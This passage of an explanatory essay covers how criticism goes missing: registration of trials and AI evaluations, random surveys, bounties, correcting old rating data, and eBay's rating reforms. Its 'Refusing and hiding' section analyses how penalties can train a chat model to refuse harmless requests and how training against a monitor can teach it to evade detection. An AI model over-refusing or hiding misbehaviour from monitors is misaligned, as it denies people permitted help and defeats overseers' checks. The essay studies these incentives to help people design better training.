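Registration also stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever came out best. If a useless treatment is tested on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one significantly favours it is 22%.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 on. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been on a public register before publication.

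Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one named in advance. Without registration, researchers could have chosen their measure after seeing the results, and about half of the trials might have counted as successes, which is close to the old rate.

But registration began for the whole group at the same time, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin considered several alternative explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about the same share used a placebo (64%, compared with 60% before). Industry money is also an unlikely cause, because it should push results towards success. A shortage of effective new drugs is harder to rule out.

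A low success rate is also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, of which only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That is still well above 8%, so something particular to heart treatment may have contributed. For example, ordinary care may have improved, leaving less for a new drug to add.

### Accepting a paper before its results

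A registered study can still go unpublished, so some journals offer *registered reports*, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the article whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

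Researchers chose which format to use. Some may choose a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, for example to check someone else's surprising claim, and that would lower the success rate even if researchers were equally honest in both formats. Scheel and colleagues therefore say only that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference.

The 96% success rate is suspicious even without the comparison. Researchers often plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study met that standard, a complete record would show an 80% success rate.

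### Registering AI evaluations

Registration proves less when the subject is a language model. A clinical trial takes years and many people know about it, but anybody can run a benchmark in an afternoon, see the result, and register the "plan" the next morning. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gets round this by committing to test models that do not exist yet. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one looks significant.)

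The researchers first tried 11 configurations of their test on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the full protocol, along with a rule for choosing future models. The rule covered mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released after that date, excluding small and special-purpose versions. Six models later qualified. Grok 4.20 was the decisive test, and the other five, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, showed whether the result persisted. Because the models were released after the protocol was registered, the researchers could not have seen their results when they wrote it. This method requires waiting for new releases, and results for the new models may not hold for the old ones.

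*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) guards against rewording the pass criteria once the answers are in, which is easy to do when the criteria are written in ordinary language. Before generating any data, the researchers put their predictions, prompts, criteria and judging scripts into one file and stored its digital fingerprint. A program recalculates the fingerprint whenever someone changes the project, so an edit to the criteria would be visible. If the researchers find a real flaw later, the original file stays in place as the reference for the experiments already run.

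Preregistering a study does not oblige anyone to publish the results, though some researchers publish even when the study fails. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that a preregistered attempt to use language models as measuring instruments failed its own reliability test. But researchers make these commitments voluntarily, and they do not bind a company that tests 27 private variants. The nearest equivalent for such a company is a ban on retracting scores.

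### Asking a random sample

Registration works when somebody plans the test, but most opinions about a chat assistant come from users who weren't planning one. The company has to seek out those opinions by picking users at random and asking each of them the same question, rather than waiting for volunteers.

Suppose that after the 140 button presses in the example, the company chooses 300 of the 9,860 silent users at random and all of them answer. About 60% of the 300 will be satisfied. Weighting their answers and the presses by the size of each group gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

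Hui and colleagues cite two experiments from 2015, one by Nosko and Tadelis on eBay and one by Fradkin and colleagues on the rental site Airbnb. In both, people who left no review had worse experiences on average than people who left one.

Random selection also protects against campaigns. If 1,000 volunteers have rated a product and 60% like it, 200 organised opponents can lower that figure to 50% by adding negative ratings. If the company samples at random from 100,000 users, those 200 people will make up 0.2% of the sample on average, however strongly they feel.

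The weakness of surveys is that many people ignore them. If only a third of those invited reply, and satisfied users reply more readily, the results will be biased upward, as the button's are. A small sample that the company follows up with reminders or payment is therefore more useful than a large one that it emails once. The sample must also include people who have stopped using the product, since their complaints are the most likely to be missing.

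### Paying people to find fault

Some faults go unreported unless somebody searches for them. A tester who spends $200 worth of time searching, with a 5% chance of finding a serious fault, needs a reward of more than $4,000 to profit on average. A *bounty* offers that reward to the first person who finds a fault.

A bounty programme is also one-sided, since it pays nothing for reports that a product works. The number of bounties paid is therefore weak evidence of quality. An unclaimed bounty can be more informative. If 100 testers each had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular fault, all of them would miss it only 0.6% of the time. But this inference depends on knowing how many people tried, because a bounty may go unclaimed only because the reward was too small.

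Bets can reward general doubt as well as specific discoveries. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model solves at least 70% of a new set of tasks next March, and it trades at 80 cents. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 50% can buy the opposite contract for 20 cents and expect a profit of 30 cents. As sceptics buy the opposite contract, the price of the original falls. Unlike a short seller, the sceptic borrows nothing and cannot lose more than the 20 cents.

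A market for bets on a model needs a claim that an outsider can settle, such as "solves 70% of these tasks" rather than "is a helpful assistant". It also needs enough money on both sides to make research worthwhile, and rules for people who can influence the outcome, because an employee who had bet against the model might otherwise profit from making it worse.

### Correcting a record that already exists

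Often the data have already been collected and nobody can go back to ask. An analyst who knows the chance of a response for each kind of verdict can then correct the estimate by weighting each recorded verdict by one divided by that chance. The corrected estimate is less precise. In the button example, the correction rests on only 20 thumbs-down presses, so the standard error doubles from about three points to about six.

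Weighting cannot correct for people who have no chance of responding. A like button records no dislikes, so weighting its data cannot produce an estimate of dislike.

When the chances of responding are unknown, the economist Charles Manski's approach is to report the range of answers that the missing data allow. Let ρ be the share of people who responded and a the share of responses that were favourable. If everyone who didn't respond was dissatisfied, the true share of satisfied people is ρa. If they were all satisfied, it is ρa + (1 − ρ). The width of the range is 1 − ρ, so only a higher response rate narrows it.

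The buttons have a response rate of 1.4%, so the approval rate among all users could be almost anything. If 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of those answers are favourable, the approval rate among everyone surveyed is between 48% and 68%. Two assistants with an 80% response rate can be ranked with certainty only if their recorded approval rates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

A modest assumption can narrow the range. Suppose an analyst is confident that satisfied users are between one and ten times as likely to press as dissatisfied ones. The recorded odds of 6 to 1 then imply that between 38% and 86% of users are satisfied. That range is still wide, but critics can see and dispute the assumption behind it, which a single corrected figure hides.

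A third approach counts missing ratings against the product. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, explain that average experience is hard to recover from ratings because buyers with a bad experience are less willing to leave one. Nosko and Tadelis dealt with this by dividing a seller's positive ratings by the seller's total transactions. Two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative would both score 99% on the usual measure. If the first made 125 sales and the second 200, they would score 79% and 50% on Nosko and Tadelis's measure.

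Nosko and Tadelis also tested the measure in an experiment. For a random group of buyers, eBay's search results gave more prominence to sellers who scored well on it, and these buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. This is good evidence that when eBay buyers leave no feedback, it tends to indicate a bad experience.

The measure ranks sellers correctly only if satisfied customers are equally likely to leave a rating whoever they bought from. A seller whose customers are busy will look worse than an equally good seller whose customers enjoy writing reviews. Once sellers know the formula, they can also raise their scores by pestering satisfied customers for positive ratings.

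### What criticism does to the people who receive it

When a complaint is missing, information is lost, but the person who receives a complaint may react badly to it. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied comments on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart, where readers could vote each other's comments up or down. The data covered 42 million comments and 140 million votes.

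"How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior" trained a program to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its words alone, as a measure of quality. It then paired commenters who had similar histories and had written comments of equal predicted quality, but whose comments readers had received differently, one well and the other badly. Any later difference between the two commenters should come from the votes.

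The down-voted authors' next three comments were worse, while the up-voted authors' comments did not improve. The down-voted authors also wrote more often:

| Votes on the comment | Change in how often the author posted |
|---|---|
| Mostly favourable | +20% |
| Mostly unfavourable | +30% |
| None | −15% |

In the following week, down-voted authors used a larger share of their own votes to down-vote others. Readers also became harsher towards them. On CNN, the share of up-votes on their later comments in the same discussion was 48 percentage points lower than expected from the wording. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad behaviour might work better than punishing it.

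The matching depends on the program's measure of quality, which correlated only weakly with the actual votes (0.22). Two comments that the program scored alike may have differed in sarcasm or spite, and a spiteful author's later comments may have been worse regardless of the votes. "Unfavourable" meant the bottom quarter of comments on each site, which on Breitbart included comments with just under 96% up-votes. Quarrels within one discussion cannot fully explain the decline, since it carried over to other discussions.

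The study also compares people who received different votes on the same sites, not sites with and without a down-vote button, so it cannot show that removing the button would improve the comments.

Its findings bear more on who should see a negative verdict than on whether to collect one. A site can record down-votes and use them to sort comments without showing them to the author, but then authors who would have learned from the criticism never see it. The objection to showing negative verdicts hardly applies to a chat assistant, because a model has no pride to hurt, and in the mathematics experiment the model learned as much from penalties as from rewards.

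On CNN, people who voted down the same comment had often voted on one another's comments before, which suggests that negative votes tend to come from connected groups. Organised attacks, like those YouTube cited as its reason for hiding dislike counts, could produce this pattern, but so could people reading the same articles.

### How eBay made sellers' ratings more honest

eBay's solution to retaliation was to remove a negative channel. In January 2008 it announced that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did. From May 2008 sellers could give buyers a positive rating or none at all.

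Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured the effect on about 5,200 sellers. They could do this because eBay had a second set of ratings, introduced a year earlier and left unchanged. Buyers gave one to five stars for things such as shipping speed, and sellers saw only averages, so they could not tell who had rated them poorly. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76, which on eBay's compressed scale is the difference between the 40th and 60th percentiles of sellers. Sellers who had been below the median gained almost three times as much as the others.

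Buyers could always give these star ratings without fear, so the rise probably reflects better service. Much of that improvement would have cost sellers little, since 43% of a sample of 470 earlier complaints mentioned poor communication and 12% mentioned slow shipping.

Hui and colleagues found the same improvement in eBay's transaction records. Disputes fell by 17%, and negative ratings fell by half even though leaving one had become safer. Buyers had become more candid, but someone who watched only the rising share of positive ratings might have concluded the opposite. A more symmetric channel can therefore produce higher ratings if the people being rated respond by doing better.

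The two studies differ on how the improvement happened. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left and concluded that existing sellers had improved their behavior. Hui and colleagues attributed 49–77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or selling less.

Their calculation separates the effect of better service from the effect of sales moving to better sellers. Suppose a bad seller and a good one each make 500 sales and get complaints about 10% and 2% of them, for a total of 60 complaints. After the change, the bad seller makes 300 sales and gets complaints about 8% of them, while the good one makes 700 and still gets complaints about 2%, for a total of 38. Complaints fall by 22, 6 because the bad seller's service improved and 16 because 200 sales moved to the good seller.

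Hui and colleagues also object that the other team began following its sellers a year before the change, and sellers who last that long seldom quit. When they applied their own method to that team's data, the share due to poor sellers losing business was still 48–58%. Counting only departures seems too narrow, since it misses a bad seller who loses half his customers but stays.

Buyers gained because eBay took away sellers' right to rate them negatively, which made sellers' ratings of buyers as one-sided as a like button. Sellers now cannot tell a buyer who never pays from one who has not been rated, because a buyer's past purchases are not public. Many large sellers protested. eBay accepted a bad measure of buyers in exchange for a better measure of sellers. That trade is sensible where buyers pay first and bear most of the risk, but it would be a poor one on a site where hosts let strangers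 into their homes. Airbnb instead hides each side's rating until both have rated or the deadline has passed, which prevents retaliation through ratings while still letting hosts and guests rate each other.

Nosko and Tadelis argue that even under the new rule, buyers who leave a negative rating may face harassment from the seller.

### Refusing and hiding

A penalty changes behaviour in whatever way is easiest, which is not always an improvement. Suppose trainers penalise a chat model for every harmful answer but record nothing when it refuses a harmless request. Refusing then never scores worse than answering, so the model may learn to refuse an ordinary programming question such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

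Even when useful answers earn points, a high penalty for harmful ones can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. The arithmetic is the same as for wrong answers on a test. If the penalty for a harmful answer is 99 times the reward for a useful one, the model scores best by answering only when the chance of harm is below 1%. Given 1,000 requests that each have a 2% chance of being harmful, it refuses them all, turning away about 980 harmless requests to stop about 20 harmful ones. That may be reasonable for requests about dangerous pathogens but not for requests about cooking. To choose a sensible penalty, developers have to count wrongful refusals as carefully as harmful answers.

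People who expect punishment can also hide what they did. If an error has a 10% chance of being discovered and the penalty is then 100, an employee who hides it faces an expected penalty of 10. Admitting the error is better for the employee only if the penalty for doing so is less than 10. Doubling every penalty doesn't change this comparison. Employees have more reason to report themselves if detection is more likely or the penalty for self-reporting is lower, as in aviation, where people who report their errors can receive immunity.

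The same reasoning applies to training an AI model against a monitor. Penalizing flagged behavior makes it less likely, but the model may have learned either to behave well or to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The monitor's record looks the same in both cases. Developers therefore need at least one check that they keep out of training, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade it.

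### Which remedy fits which fault

| How the bad news is lost | Example | Remedy | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising takes more effort than praising | Thumbs down opens a form | Equal effort for both, checked against a random sample | Surveys interrupt users, and some will not answer |
| Critics fear retaliation | eBay before 2008 | Anonymous averages, simultaneous ratings, or no power to retaliate | The person criticised may lose a fair way to reply |
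| Dissatisfied people leave without a word | Former users of an assistant | Random sample that includes former users, or counting silence as criticism | Silence can also mean that people are busy |
| Someone withdraws weak results | Unpublished drug trials, private leaderboard tests | Registration, acceptance before results, a ban on retraction | Fewer people will try risky ideas |
| Researchers pick the best of many outcomes | Heart trials before 2000 | A main outcome named in advance | An unexpected real benefit counts for less |
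| Errors count as zero | Benchmarks that reward guessing | Penalties for wrong answers | Too many refusals if the penalty is too high |
| The judge passes bad work | Lenient AI judges | Expert labels on a random sample of each model's answers | Expert time |
| Nobody is paid to look | Flaws in a released model | Bounties, or bets against a claim | Bounties need a count of searchers, and bets need a claim that an outsider can settle |
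| Those who know have reason to hide it | Safety incidents | Immunity for reporters and independent detection | Some people escape punishment |
| The data are old and nobody can ask again | Archived button presses | Weights if response rates are known, worst-case bounds if not | Noisy estimates or wide ranges |
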